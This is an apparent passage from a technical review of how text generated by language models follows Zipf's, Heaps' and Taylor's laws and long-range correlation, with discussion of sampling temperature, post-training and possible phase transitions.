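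(His wording puts the first half in the numerator, which would give values above 1 for any text whose vocabulary growth slows, but his values are far below 1.) A text whose second half only repeats the first has R = 0. The human books had a mean R of 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

For Zipf's law, he fitted a power law to each text's token counts and calculated the average percentage error of the fit. For the human books, the mean error was about 16 per cent (0.156). This error measures how straight the curve is on a log-log plot but ignores its slope, so a text with a straight curve and the wrong exponent could still score well.

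| Base models | Temperature with the highest R | Highest R, compared with the books | Temperature with the smallest Zipf error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Granite, Llama 1B | 1 | similar | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | clearly higher | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Llama 3B, 8B and 70B | about 2 | lower | 1.3 to 1.5 |

Within the first group, model size did not affect the best temperature or the highest R. The three larger Llama models fit best at much higher temperatures, but even there they fit both laws less well than the first group, and their best temperature for Zipf's law differs from their best for Heaps' law. Mikhaylovskiy doesn't explain why these models differ.

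### The shift after instruction tuning

In every model, instruction tuning raised the temperature at which the Zipf error was smallest. The increase was small for the Llama models and the mixture-of-experts models but large for the Qwen models, where it may also grow with model size. The minimum in Zipf error also became much less pronounced for the Qwen models.

After instruction tuning, R also peaked at a higher temperature in most models. The shift was again small for the mixtures of experts and large for Qwen, whose peak also became lower and flatter. In Llama 3B, the peak instead moved to a lower temperature and became higher.

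This study's strength is that it compares each base model with its own tuned version. The two versions normally have the same design and pretraining, and here they also wrote under the same conditions, so the difference between them comes from post-training. The comparisons between ChatGPT and people could not separate the effect of post-training from the effects of these other factors. But the study can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because companies release only the finished model, after fine-tuning, preference training and any other steps.

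### How far R can be trusted

Under an exact Heaps' law, R depends only on the exponent. A text of n tokens has k n^β distinct tokens in total and k (n/2)^β in its first half, so

R = (k n^β − k (n/2)^β) / (k (n/2)^β) = 2^β − 1

With β = 0.80, the average for tokens in the human books, R should be 0.74. The measured value of 0.17 corresponds to β = 0.23. Both figures can be right only if the curve bends a great deal, rising steeply at first and almost levelling off by the end of the book. That is possible for tokens, since a tokenizer has a fixed list of them and only some of the list is useful in any one language. Mikhaylovskiy himself notes that tokens behave like words only up to about 10,000 tokens. (He also suggests that in long texts vocabulary may grow like n/log n, but this would give an R of about 0.86 at 24,000 tokens and more in longer texts, so it can't explain a value of 0.17.)

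Because of the bend, R depends on length. *War and Peace* has more than half a million words, while most of the model texts probably weren't much longer than the minimum of 24,000 tokens. Mikhaylovskiy doesn't mention cutting the books to the length of the model texts, and a mean as low as 0.17 suggests that he used them whole. If so, he compared the flat end of long human curves with a much earlier part of the models' curves. The first 24,000 tokens of a novel would probably have an R well above 0.17, since even an exponent of 0.6 would give 0.52. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), a theoretical study of randomly generated grammars, also predicts that the Heaps exponent changes with corpus size, so there is no reason to expect human text to have the same R at all lengths.

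The models that seem to match human text at temperature 1 may therefore have a lower R than human text of the same length, and Mixtral, whose R looks too high, may be closer to it. Averaging adds another uncertainty. If a quarter of a model's texts had an R of 0.68 and the rest were stuck in loops, the mean would be 0.17, though none of the texts would look like the books.

The location of the peak is more reliable than its height, because finding it requires no human benchmark. The fall in R at temperatures above the peak is still puzzling. Mikhaylovskiy reports that R falls because the gibberish mostly consists of tokens that the text has already used. But R would stay high in completely random text. If every token in a vocabulary of V tokens were equally likely, R would be about e^(−n/2V), or 0.89 for 24,000 draws from 100,000 tokens. Perhaps the models were still far from completely random.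 The fall may also be partly due to Mikhaylovskiy counting tokens with a different tokenizer from the one most of the models use, since it can break odd strings into short pieces that soon repeat. If so, the position of the peak depends partly on the choice of tokenizer.

Two other choices limit how far the results apply to ordinary use. He ran the models in 4-bit form, with each weight rounded to one of sixteen levels to save memory. Rounding can change the scores of rare tokens, and he did not run the same models at full precision for comparison. He also started every text from one random token. This is reasonable for a base model, but people normally give an instruction-tuned model a request and get a much shorter answer.

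He also tested a longer prompt, 2,000 tokens of *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, on the models under three billion parameters. The temperature with the best Zipf fit hardly changed, but R was more sensitive. At low temperatures, some models produced only tokens that had already appeared in the prompt, and the peaks in R generally moved to higher temperatures. His summary that prompting makes no difference to the best temperature therefore holds for the Zipf error but not for R.

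### Is there a phase transition?

Mikhaylovskiy compares these results to the way a magnet loses its magnetism when heated. Below a critical temperature, the magnet's atoms line up with one another, and above it they point in random directions. At the critical temperature, the correlation between two atoms decays as a power law of the distance between them. In this analogy, repetitive text corresponds to the ordered state and gibberish to the disordered one. Natural-looking text, with its power laws, would exist only at the boundary between the two.

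Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) provide the main evidence in *Critical Phase Transition in Large Language Models*. They generated texts with the smallest GPT-2 and replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. They then measured how much a proper noun at one position raises the chance of another proper noun further on. At a temperature of 0.3, this correlation levelled off above zero, as it would in a text that repeats forever. It decayed as a power law at a temperature of 1 and faster at 1.7.

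They also added up the correlations over the whole text. If a real phase transition exists, this sum should keep growing with text length on one side of the critical temperature and settle at a finite value on the other. They found this pattern, with the boundary at a temperature near 1. In a June 2026 revision, they found it again in Pythia base models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and in models trained on Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. The critical behaviour was absent at the start of training and appeared after about 100 steps, so it depends on what the model learns from text and not on temperature sampling alone.

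Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that natural language is itself critical. They support this by showing that the Pythia models predict human text best at temperature 1, close to the transition. But a best temperature of 1 is almost guaranteed, because training minimises the prediction loss at that temperature. The location of the transition is more interesting, because nothing in the training objective requires it to be near 1.

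Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between Them*, looked for the same three states in another way. He had two small models, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B and the instruction-tuned Phi-3-Mini, continue the opening of *Moby-Dick* until the text was 10,000 words or tokens long. He represented words as lists of numbers that reflect their meanings and measured how similar words were at different distances from each other in the text. At low temperatures, the similarity rose and fell in a regular cycle as the distance increased. In one text, Qwen wrote "in the act of devouring a man", then a whale, then a ship, then started again with the man.

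He puts the end of this periodic state at about 0.8, but he sampled in steps of 0.3 and had no texts between 0.7 and 1.0. In the range from 0.7 to 1.0, he found power-law decay only up to distances of about 2,000 words. Over distances up to 6,000 words, he found no reliable power law in Qwen's text at any temperature. At a true critical point, the power law would continue as far as one can measure, so his "critical" texts are critical only over a limited range of distances.

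Within one model, a phase transition should also happen at the same temperature whichever quantity one measures. The evidence for this is poor. For Qwen2.5 models, the autocorrelations suggest about 0.8, R peaks at 1, and the Zipf error is smallest between 1.0 and 1.2. Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, calculated a kind of energy from the similarity between the tokens in a text and found a transition near 1.2 in Qwen2.5 models of every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. These values are fairly close, and coarse temperature steps and short texts might explain the differences. The gap is harder to explain this way for the larger Llama models, where Heaps' law suggests 2 and Zipf's law about 1.4 in the same set of texts. An earlier study of GPT-2 by Sebastián Bahamondes reported a transition near 0.1, which Nakaishi and colleagues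 think must be a different one.

Another test is whether the change gets sharper as texts get longer, because a true transition and a gradual change can look the same in a finite text. Nakaishi and colleagues varied the length, so their evidence is the best so far. Mikhaylovskiy did not do this for R or for the Zipf error, so a peak in either could be the temperature at which two gradual changes balance. Guo (2026), in the conference talk *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, reported a sharp peak in a similar measure of correlation.

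The strongest objection to treating power laws as evidence of a critical temperature comes from *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026). Kühn and Rosenow built an artificial language in which each text grows as a tree. One symbol produces two, each of those produces two more, and after ten rounds the text has 1,024 tokens. They knew the exact probability of every next token, so they could test the effect of temperature without errors from training. The correlation between tokens decayed approximately as a power law at every temperature they tried. Higher temperatures weakened the correlation and made its decay steeper, but the change was smooth, and they found no critical temperature.

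A simplified version with only two symbols shows why. Two tokens that are r positions apart typically have their common ancestor about log₂ r levels up, so the path between them through the tree has about 2 log₂ r steps. If each step keeps a fraction q of the correlation, what remains is

q^(2 log₂ r) = r^(2 log₂ q)

which is a power law in r. With q = 0.8 the exponent is about −0.64. The analogy suggests that a different temperature changes q, and with it the exponent, but leaves the form of the law alone.

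If human language has this kind of nested structure, with words inside phrases and topics inside larger topics, a model could produce power-law correlations over a wide range of temperatures. Finding them at temperature 1 then wouldn't show that the model is at a critical point. Kühn and Rosenow don't claim to have ruled out phase transitions in real models. Their artificial language has only 16 symbols and a completely regular tree structure, and at high temperatures the correlations were so weak that as few as three points remained for the fit. The language also doesn't reproduce the endless loops that real models fall into at low temperatures. Those loops may depend on how a trained network responds to its own repetitions.

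Long texts from these models fit Zipf's and Heaps' laws best in a limited range of temperatures. This holds whether the boundaries of that range are sharp or gradual, which is disputed.

Nakaishi and colleagues also offer an explanation for why modern assistants rarely repeat themselves, even at temperatures well below 1. Away from the critical point, a model can write naturally for some length before it starts repeating itself. In current models, that length may be longer than any text people ask for. If so, a text of 24,000 tokens generated at a temperature of 0.7 might become repetitive, even though an ordinary answer at that temperature may look fine.

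### Can a higher temperature undo post-training?

According to Mikhaylovskiy, instruction-tuned models have a higher optimal temperature because post-training concentrates probability on fewer tokens at each point, and a higher temperature spreads it out again. His results with R and the Zipf error fit this explanation but don't test it directly, since he didn't measure the probabilities in those experiments.

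*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) provides some separate evidence by finding the temperature at which a given model would have been most likely to produce a text. With the base model Qwen3 14B, estimates for human texts were near 1, from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for jokes and news. When models estimated the temperature of text from other models, some post-trained models, but no base models, consistently gave values that were too high. A model that concentrates its probability on a few words assigns low probability to ordinary word choices, and the method can only account for those choices with a high temperature. The effect was typical of the reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training smaller models on its own model's output, though the texts were only 200 tokens long.

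The peak of R for the Qwen models became lower and flatter as it moved, so post-training must have changed something that a single temperature setting doesn't reverse. If post-training had only narrowed the distribution, temperature could reverse the change completely. For example, if it had multiplied every score by 1.5, sampling at a temperature of 1.5 would divide the scores by the same number and give back exactly the base model's probabilities. The peak of R would then move from 1 to 1.5 and keep its height.

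Post-training may narrow some choices more than others. Suppose a base model gives two equally suitable words probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and post-training changes these to 0.69 and 0.31. Sampling the post-trained model at a temperature of 2 restores the original values. But elsewhere in the text, both models may give the right word a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the chance of the wrong word there rises to about 9 per cent. Over twenty such points, the chance of getting every word right falls from 82 to about 15 per cent. Post-training can also reorder the candidates, so that a word that was less probable in the base model becomes the most probable. Raising the temperature can't undo this, because it brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order.

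Raising the temperature can also reduce accuracy. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports results for thirteen models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points and the other seven lost at most 10. Raising the temperature to make a model's vocabulary curve more human could therefore cause many more mistakes in some models than in others.

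When the best temperature is higher after post-training, the most likely reason is that the model's token probabilities are more concentrated at any given temperature. The size of the shift does not measure how much variety the model has lost. R and the Zipf error both describe single long texts, and a temperature that brings them closer to human values may not restore the variety among separate answers to the same question, or the correlation between distant parts of a text.

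## Do models cluster words as human writers do?

The best neural models of 2019 clustered words almost as strongly as their human training text, while simpler models of the time did not cluster words at all. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for models released in 2025 or 2026. Fits to Zipf's and Heaps' laws can't show whether these newer models cluster words, because a book with its words shuffled follows both laws about as well as the original.

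A word tied to a topic tends to appear many times in a few pages and then disappear. Taylor's law measures how strong this tendency is across a text's whole vocabulary.

### Taylor's law for words

For each distinct word, one calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its counts in equal segments of the text. Each word then gives one point on a log-log plot of σ against μ. Taylor's law holds if the points lie near a straight line, so that

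σ ∝ μ^ζ

and the slope of the line is the Taylor exponent ζ.

Suppose a sea story has ten segments, and the words "perhaps" and "harpoon" each occur 20 times.

| Word | Counts in the ten segments | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| perhaps | 0, 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| harpoon | 0, 0, 0, 12, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 4.1 |

"Harpoon" and "perhaps" are equally common in the story, but every use of "harpoon" is in one part, so its count varies about three times as much across the text. Shuffling the story's words would scatter "harpoon" as widely as "perhaps".

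In a shuffled text, a word has nearly the same probability p at every position, whatever the other words are. Its count in a segment of L words then has mean Lp and variance Lp(1 − p). Since p is small for almost every word, the variance is close to the mean, so σ is close to √μ and ζ is 0.5. A word with a mean count of 2 would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, close to the value for "perhaps".

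Clustering raises ζ above 0.5 because it increases the standard deviation σ by a larger factor for common words than for rare ones. If it doubled every word's σ, the line would move up but keep its slope. A word that occurs once in a book can't cluster, so its σ is about √μ with or without shuffling. The more often a word occurs, the further its σ can rise above √μ, which makes the line steeper.

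Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico (2026), in *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling*, express this as a sum of two terms:

σ² = μ + Ωμ²

The first term is the noise that comes from counting a limited number of words. The second reflects real changes in how often the word appears, and Ω measures the size of those changes. Ω is about 3.7 for "harpoon" and about zero for "perhaps". The first term dominates when μ is small, giving a slope of 0.5. As μ grows, the second term becomes dominant and the slope approaches 1. The words in a text have many different values of Ω, and Allegri and colleagues argue that the apparent power law is a blend of the words' separate curves.

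If so, ζ depends on segment length and the number of rare words, as well as on how strongly words cluster. Longer segments raise every μ, which raises ζ. Rare words lower ζ towards 0.5. Text from assistants often has fewer rare words than human text, which could raise its ζ even if its words cluster no more strongly.

### Values for human text

*Taylor's Law for Human Linguistic Sequences* (Kobayashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2018) measured the Taylor exponent of 1,142 long single-author texts in 14 languages, using segments of 5,620 words. The average exponent was 0.58 for English and ranged from 0.55 for Finnish to 0.61 for Chinese. No real text had an exponent as low as 0.5. *Moby Dick* had 0.58, and ten shuffled versions had 0.50. Among the common words in the novel, "whale", "captain" and "sailor" had some of the largest spreads for their frequency, while "to", "that" and "with" had some of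 the smallest.

A higher exponent does not mean better writing. The few books above 0.63 included dictionaries and Bibles, which have a fixed style. Children's speech averaged 0.68, and computer code and music both averaged 0.79. Kobayashi and Tanaka-Ishii attribute these values to fixed expressions, in which certain words always occur together in the same proportions. If every word in a text did this, ζ would be 1. A model could therefore fail the test by scattering its words too evenly, which lowers ζ, or by repeating formulas, which raises it.

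They also found that ζ grows with segment length, starting from 0.5 for segments of one word, as the two-term formula predicts. One can therefore compare exponents only if they were measured with the same segment length.

### Other uses of the same names

Some researchers use the variance σ² instead of the standard deviation, which doubles the exponent. *A Comparison of Two Fluctuation Analyses for Natural Language Clustering Phenomena* (2020) lists 1.16 for English books and 1.58 for music, twice the values above.

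Gerlach and Altmann applied the other form of Taylor's law to vocabulary size in 2014. That form requires many texts and doesn't take into account where words fall within them. The version with segments can be applied to a single text, but it doesn't measure differences between texts.

The clustering of a word, also called burstiness, can be measured directly from the gaps between the word's occurrences. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. If the gaps are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 480 words, the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 190, and the burstiness is 1.9. A rare word scattered at random has a burstiness of about 1.

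They extended the measure from single words to groups of words with related meanings. In each of 28 literary and scientific texts, they found the 20 directions along which the meanings of the words varied most, and recorded when the text used a word from the top 5 per cent in each direction. In every text, the gaps between these words were more uneven than in a shuffled version. They were also more uneven than in a rearrangement that had the original's long-range correlation in word frequency. So a text can have this correlation without clustering related words as strongly as the original does, and a model may reproduce the correlation but not the clustering.

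Research on detecting AI writing uses "burstiness" for properties other than word clustering. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) uses it for variation in sentence length, and *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) uses it for the variance of perplexity between sentences. Low burstiness in either sense does not show that the words in a model's text are spread evenly.

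### Models before the large language model

The main comparison of models is *Evaluating Computational Language Models with Scaling Properties of Natural Language* (Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019). The researchers trained a range of models on each of two standard collections, about two million running words of Wikipedia and 0.9 million of the *Wall Street Journal*. They then had every model generate a million words and compared the output with the training text.

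The simplest models were n-gram models, which choose each word based on the two or four words before it. Recurrent neural networks keep a summary of the text so far and update it with each word. The GRU and the LSTM are recurrent networks with gates that control what stays in this summary, and the AWD-LSTM is an LSTM with extra measures against memorising its training data. Some versions had a cache, which raises the probability of words that appeared recently in a similar context.

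| Text | Perplexity (Wikipedia) | Heaps exponent (Wikipedia) | Taylor exponent (Wikipedia) | Taylor exponent (*Wall Street Journal*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Human, shuffled | – | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best 3-gram model | 204 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Simple recurrent network | 165 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LSTM | 113 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GRU | 96 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
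| AWD-LSTM | 64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| AWD-LSTM, cache and mixed outputs | 59 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| AWD-LSTM, cache | 50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

("Mixed outputs" means that the network combines several probability distributions for the next word.)

Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii concluded that Zipf's and Heaps' laws could not distinguish these models. Every model in the table followed both laws, and so did shuffled text. They judged Zipf's law by looking at the curves and did not fit an exponent, so they could have missed small differences. But a model can pass both tests just by using each word about as often as the training text does. To pass the Taylor test, it has to use a topic's words repeatedly over a passage of hundreds or thousands of words and then stop using them.

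Reproducing common phrases is not enough to produce this clustering. Shuffling the human text in ten-word blocks kept most phrases intact but still lowered ζ to 0.50. A grammar that generated each sentence separately also scored 0.50. So did a model that repeated earlier words in proportion to how often they had occurred, because it was more likely to repeat words that were common in the whole text so far than words from the current topic.

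The researchers also favored Taylor's law because models that predicted text better tended to have higher exponents, though the relation was loose. On Wikipedia, an AWD-LSTM with mixed outputs but no cache had slightly lower perplexity than the plain AWD-LSTM (62 versus 64), but an exponent of only 0.54. On the *Wall Street Journal*, most of the gated networks had exponents within 0.02 of that of shuffled text. Each exponent comes from a single generated text, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

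Zipf's law did reveal one failure that Taylor's law could not, in captions written by SeqGAN, a network trained to produce text that a second network classifies as real. SeqGAN used 1,822 distinct words in about 118,000 running words, while people used 6,095 in about 106,000. The Taylor exponent could not show this failure because the human captions, a list of unrelated sentences, already had an exponent of 0.50. Taylor's law is only useful as a test on text that stays with its topics for some time.

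A model that transforms a human text can preserve its clustering. Kobayashi and Tanaka-Ishii measured an English version of *Les Misérables* from Google's neural translation system and got 0.57, the same as for the French original, although the system had translated it in pieces of 5,000 characters. A character-based LSTM that generated its own text after training on Shakespeare scored only 0.50. A test of current models would also need to separate rewriting from generation, since an assistant that rewrites a document is given the document's topics.

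The networks in these 2019 results learned from at most about two million words, and training adjusted them over stretches of only 70 words or characters at a time. Current models learn from vastly more text and can refer directly to words thousands of positions back, so they would probably score above 0.5, but the 2019 results are little evidence of whether they would match human text.

### Evidence on newer models

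The most recent exponents for single words seem to be for GPT-3.5. *LLM-Generated Natural Language Meets Scaling Laws* (Wang, Xu and Ren, 2024) reports an exponent of 0.68 for GPT-3.5's essays and 0.63 for human essays.

Later measurements may be lacking partly because the test needs very long texts. Mikhaylovskiy generated texts of 24,000 tokens to test Zipf's and Heaps' laws, and each would give only about three segments of 5,620 words. Shorter segments would give more counts, but they also bring ζ closer to 0.5 and make differences harder to see.

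The closest evidence on later models is about repetition at very short distances. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave one essay question to 240 people and asked four ChatGPT models to answer it 30 times each. They measured how often a word recurred within 20 words of its last use, counting forms such as "say" and "said" as the same word. ChatGPT repeated words much less than people did, and whether a person or a model wrote the essay accounted for about 61 per cent of the variation in this measure. The two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, repeated words less than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The human essays did not differ reliably by education or by whether English was the writer's first language.

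ChatGPT therefore seems to avoid repeating a word in quick succession, and the newer models differed more from people in this respect. But this doesn't show whether its words cluster over longer distances. A writer can vary the wording within every sentence and still use "harpoon" in only one chapter. If a model replaces a topic's main word with many synonyms, though, each of those words would cluster less, and the text's Taylor exponent could fall even though the text stays on topic.

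### How much vocabulary size varies between texts

Theory explains the other form of Taylor's law better, but this form hasn't been tested on models either. Mazzolini and colleagues measured 3,034 books from Project Gutenberg and 50,000 Wikipedia articles and found that the variance of vocabulary size grows approximately as the square of its mean, as Altmann and Gerlach had reported for Wikipedia. They found the same relation for the kinds of brick in LEGO sets and the families of protein parts in bacterial genomes.

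Independent draws from one list of word frequencies can't produce this relation. If word i has probability q(i) of appearing at least once in a text of a given length, the expected number of distinct words is the sum of all the q(i). The variance is the sum of q(i)(1 − q(i)), which can't exceed the expected number. If texts average 2,000 distinct words, the standard deviation of that count is therefore at most √2,000, or about 45.

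Topics add another source of variation. Suppose that texts on topic t have an average of k(t) n^β distinct words after n running words, so that all topics share a Heaps exponent but some need a richer vocabulary than others. By the law of total variance, the variance among all texts is the average variance within a topic plus the variance of the topics' averages:

Var(V) = E[Var(V | t)] + Var(E[V | t])

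The topic averages all grow in proportion to n^β, so the differences between them grow in proportion to the overall mean. The second term is therefore C² times the square of the mean, where C is the standard deviation of k(t) divided by its average. The first term is usually no larger than the mean. If C is 0.2 and the mean is 2,000, the first term is at most about 2,000 and the second is 160,000, which gives a standard deviation of about 400. The second term dominates once the mean is well above 1/C², which is 25 words here.

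Mazzolini and colleagues also examined a different explanation, that a varied vocabulary leads to further variety. In their models, the probability that the next word is new is proportional to V^b/n^c. The variance grows as the square of the mean only if b approaches 1, which makes the probability proportional to V/n. If b is below one half, the variance grows in proportion to the mean.

Human texts do behave as if they had this feedback. When books are compared after the same number of words, those that have used more distinct words so far also add more new ones over the next hundred. But differences in topic would produce the same pattern. If a text's vocabulary V grows with its length n as k(t) n^β, where k depends on the topic t, new words arrive at a rate of βV/n. At any given length, texts on topics with a larger k therefore have more distinct words and add new ones faster. Mazzolini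 and colleagues conclude that these measurements can't distinguish the two explanations, although they consider topics the simpler one.

They looked for this feedback in GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B Instruct by prompting the models with random words. They drew the words from Gutenberg books according to frequency, so the prompts had no topic and differed in vocabulary only by chance. They cut the outputs to a fixed length, 330 words for GPT-2 and 200 or 400 for Llama. The variety of the output rose roughly linearly with that of the prompt.

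Mazzolini and colleagues call the feedback an emergent property of large language models, but they add that a prompt might instead select among hidden topics or styles that the model learned in training. Copying could also explain the relation, because they counted all distinct words in the output, whereas the theory concerns only words that are new to the whole text, including the prompt. A model that only reused words from its prompt could show the same relation, since a more varied prompt offers more words to reuse.

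The prompts also varied little in their number of distinct words. They consisted of independent draws, so the limit on the variance applies, and if they averaged 150 distinct words, the standard deviation would be at most about 12. Many curves look straight over such a short range. The researchers don't report the temperature or the number of prompts, and they had no human continuations for comparison.

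Above all, the experiment doesn't test either form of Taylor's law, because it measures neither how the variance of vocabulary size grows with the mean across a model's texts nor whether words cluster within each text. Measuring the variance could reveal a loss of diversity across texts. In simulations by Mazzolini and colleagues, the variance grew as the square of the mean when each text had its own topic, but only in proportion to the mean when every text had the same mixture of topics. If an assistant wrote on many subjects in much the same vocabulary, C would be smaller than for human writers, and its texts would differ less in vocabulary size than human texts of the same lengths.

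## Do models reproduce the long-range correlation of human text?

Large base models sampled at a temperature of 1 come close to human text over a few hundred tokens. The evidence over longer distances comes from older or smaller models, which did much worse. Text from a 2017 network had almost no long-range correlation, while a text from GPT-2 had far more than human text.

Taylor's law shows whether a word's occurrences cluster, but unlike long-range correlation, it does not depend on how far apart the clusters are. Reordering the segments of a book would not change its Taylor exponent.

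### Turning text into numbers

Correlation is calculated from numbers, so researchers first convert the text into a numerical sequence. In *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences*, Montemurro and Degli Esposti (2026) replace each word with its frequency rank. Other researchers use the length of each word or sentence, or write a 1 wherever a chosen letter or word occurs and a 0 everywhere else.

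Two newer methods need a trained model. The first replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The second replaces each token with its surprisal, −log p, which is also the loss used in pretraining.

The choice of method affects the result. In the texts that Degli Esposti and Montemurro rearranged, the word ranks kept their long-range correlation but the word meanings lost it. A generated text could therefore match human text by one method but not by another, and exponents from different methods are not comparable.

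### Autocorrelation

The autocorrelation function C(s) measures how similar the numbers s positions apart tend to be. For a sequence x(1), …, x(N) with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

C(s) = Σ (x(i) − μ)(x(i + s) − μ) / ((N − s)σ²)

where the sum runs over all N − s pairs at that distance. A pair raises the sum if both numbers are above the mean or both are below it, and lowers the sum if they are on opposite sides. In shuffled text these contributions roughly cancel, so C(s) is close to zero at every distance.

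In human text, C(s) falls slowly, as a power of the distance. The main alternative, exponential decay, is much faster at long distances. This table compares the power law s^(−0.6) with an exponential that loses 10 per cent at every step, both starting from 1.

| Distance | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | practically zero |

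The exponential is actually higher at a distance of 10, so one can't tell the two apart without measuring over long distances.

If a model chooses each word from a fixed number of preceding words, the correlations in its text decay exponentially with distance, unless it gets stuck in a cycle. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov, 2023) cites a theorem by Henry Lin and Max Tegmark to support this, and argues that current kinds of language model may be unsuitable for long texts. But the theorem doesn't set the rate of decay, so a model that uses many thousands of preceding words might follow a power law over any distance people are likely to measure.

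### Detrended fluctuation analysis and the Hurst exponent

At long distances C(s) is small and noisy. Detrended fluctuation analysis avoids this problem by adding up the numbers and measuring how far the running total wanders. It has five steps:

1. Subtract the mean from every number and keep a running total.
2. Cut the running total into segments of L positions.
3. Fit a straight line to each segment and subtract it, so that a slow trend across the text does not look like correlation.
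4. Calculate the typical size of what is left (the root mean square), F(L).
5. Repeat this for many values of L and plot F(L) against L on a log-log plot.

If the points lie near a straight line, then

F(L) ∝ L^H

and the slope H is an estimate of the Hurst exponent. With independent numbers, values above and below the mean largely cancel and H is 0.5, so making the segments four times as long doubles F. If high values tend to occur near other high values, even at long distances, the total wanders further. At H = 0.75, segments four times as long give an F about 2.8 times as large.

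When C(s) decays as s^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, H = 1 − γ/2. The power law in the table has γ = 0.6, so H = 0.7. According to Montemurro and Degli Esposti, H is usually between 0.6 and 0.8 for human texts. Using word ranks, Degli Esposti and Montemurro measured an H of 0.70 in *Great Expectations*, 0.72 in *War and Peace*, 0.77 in *On the Origin of Species* and 0.78 in *Ulysses*.

Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024), in *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, estimated H from surprisal instead, using the rescaled-range method. This method divides the range of the running total over n tokens by the standard deviation of the surprisals, and fits the result to n^H. Using the first 2,000 tokens of long documents, they found an H of about 0.70, with 0.79 for computer code and 0.74 for Wikipedia. A collection of mathematics questions had an H of 0.50, as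 expected if each question is unrelated to the one before.

They also measured the Hölder exponent S, which describes self-similarity, or how closely a sequence's statistical pattern at small scales matches its pattern at large scales. They estimated S by fitting τ^(−S) to the probability that the running total barely changes over τ tokens. Human text had an S of about 0.59.

### Where the correlation comes from

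Grammar mostly works within sentences, so it can't easily explain a dependence over thousands of words. Shuffling a book's sentences while keeping each one intact lowers H substantially, so much of the correlation must come from the order in which the writer takes up topics and events.

Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti (2012), in *On the origin of long-range correlations in texts*, explain how topics can affect even the letters of a text. For each of ten novels, they made 41 sequences of zeros and ones that marked the positions of particular letters and words, or of all vowels. They then shuffled the gaps between the ones, which keeps the lengths of the gaps but changes their order. These are their results for one word and one letter in *War and Peace*, with their exponents converted to H:

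| Sequence | Burstiness | H | Correlation after shuffling the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prince" | 3.86 | 0.84 | remains |
| "e" | 0.83 | 0.70 | disappears |

The word "prince" is common in some parts of the novel and absent from others, so the gaps between its occurrences are very uneven, and this is enough to produce long-range correlation. The letter "e" is in so many words that its gaps are short and fairly even. But it is slightly more frequent in some parts of the book than in others because the vocabulary changes with the topic, and these slow changes in frequency also produce long-range correlation.

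The count of a letter is the sum of its counts in all the words that contain it. Over long enough stretches of text, the words with the strongest long-range correlation account for most of the variation in this sum. So correlation passes from topics to words and from words to letters, while burstiness is lost in the process. This explains why researchers find long-range correlation with many ways of turning text into numbers.

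Narrative has a similar effect. In *War and Peace*, Degli Esposti and Montemurro found strong clustering of words for physical movement, such as "walked" and "screaming", which they attribute to the battle and campaign chapters. The burstiness of these words was 2.02, compared with 0.97 after shuffling. *Fractal Illusions* (2025) points out that the correlation in sentence length is harder to explain, since writers can split almost any long sentence in two.

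The correlation may decay as a power law because scenes are nested within chapters and chapters within larger parts. Correlation also decays approximately as a power law in Kühn and Rosenow's artificial language, which has a tree-like structure.

### Too little correlation, then too much

The first clear failure to reproduce long-range correlation came from an LSTM. In *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017) trained one LSTM on the works of Shakespeare and another on the *Wall Street Journal* to generate text one character at a time. The Zipf curve of the generated Shakespeare was almost identical to the original's, and its vocabulary grew only slightly too fast. A sample of that text reads, "and you gracious inherites and what saist i should agge the guest."

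To measure correlation, they marked the rarest sixteenth of the words in each text, listed the gaps between these words and calculated the autocorrelation of the gaps. For the real Shakespeare, the autocorrelation fell slowly, as a power law, up to a distance of about 1,000 gaps. For the newspaper, it fell faster but stayed positive up to about 100. For the generated texts, it was close to zero at every distance.

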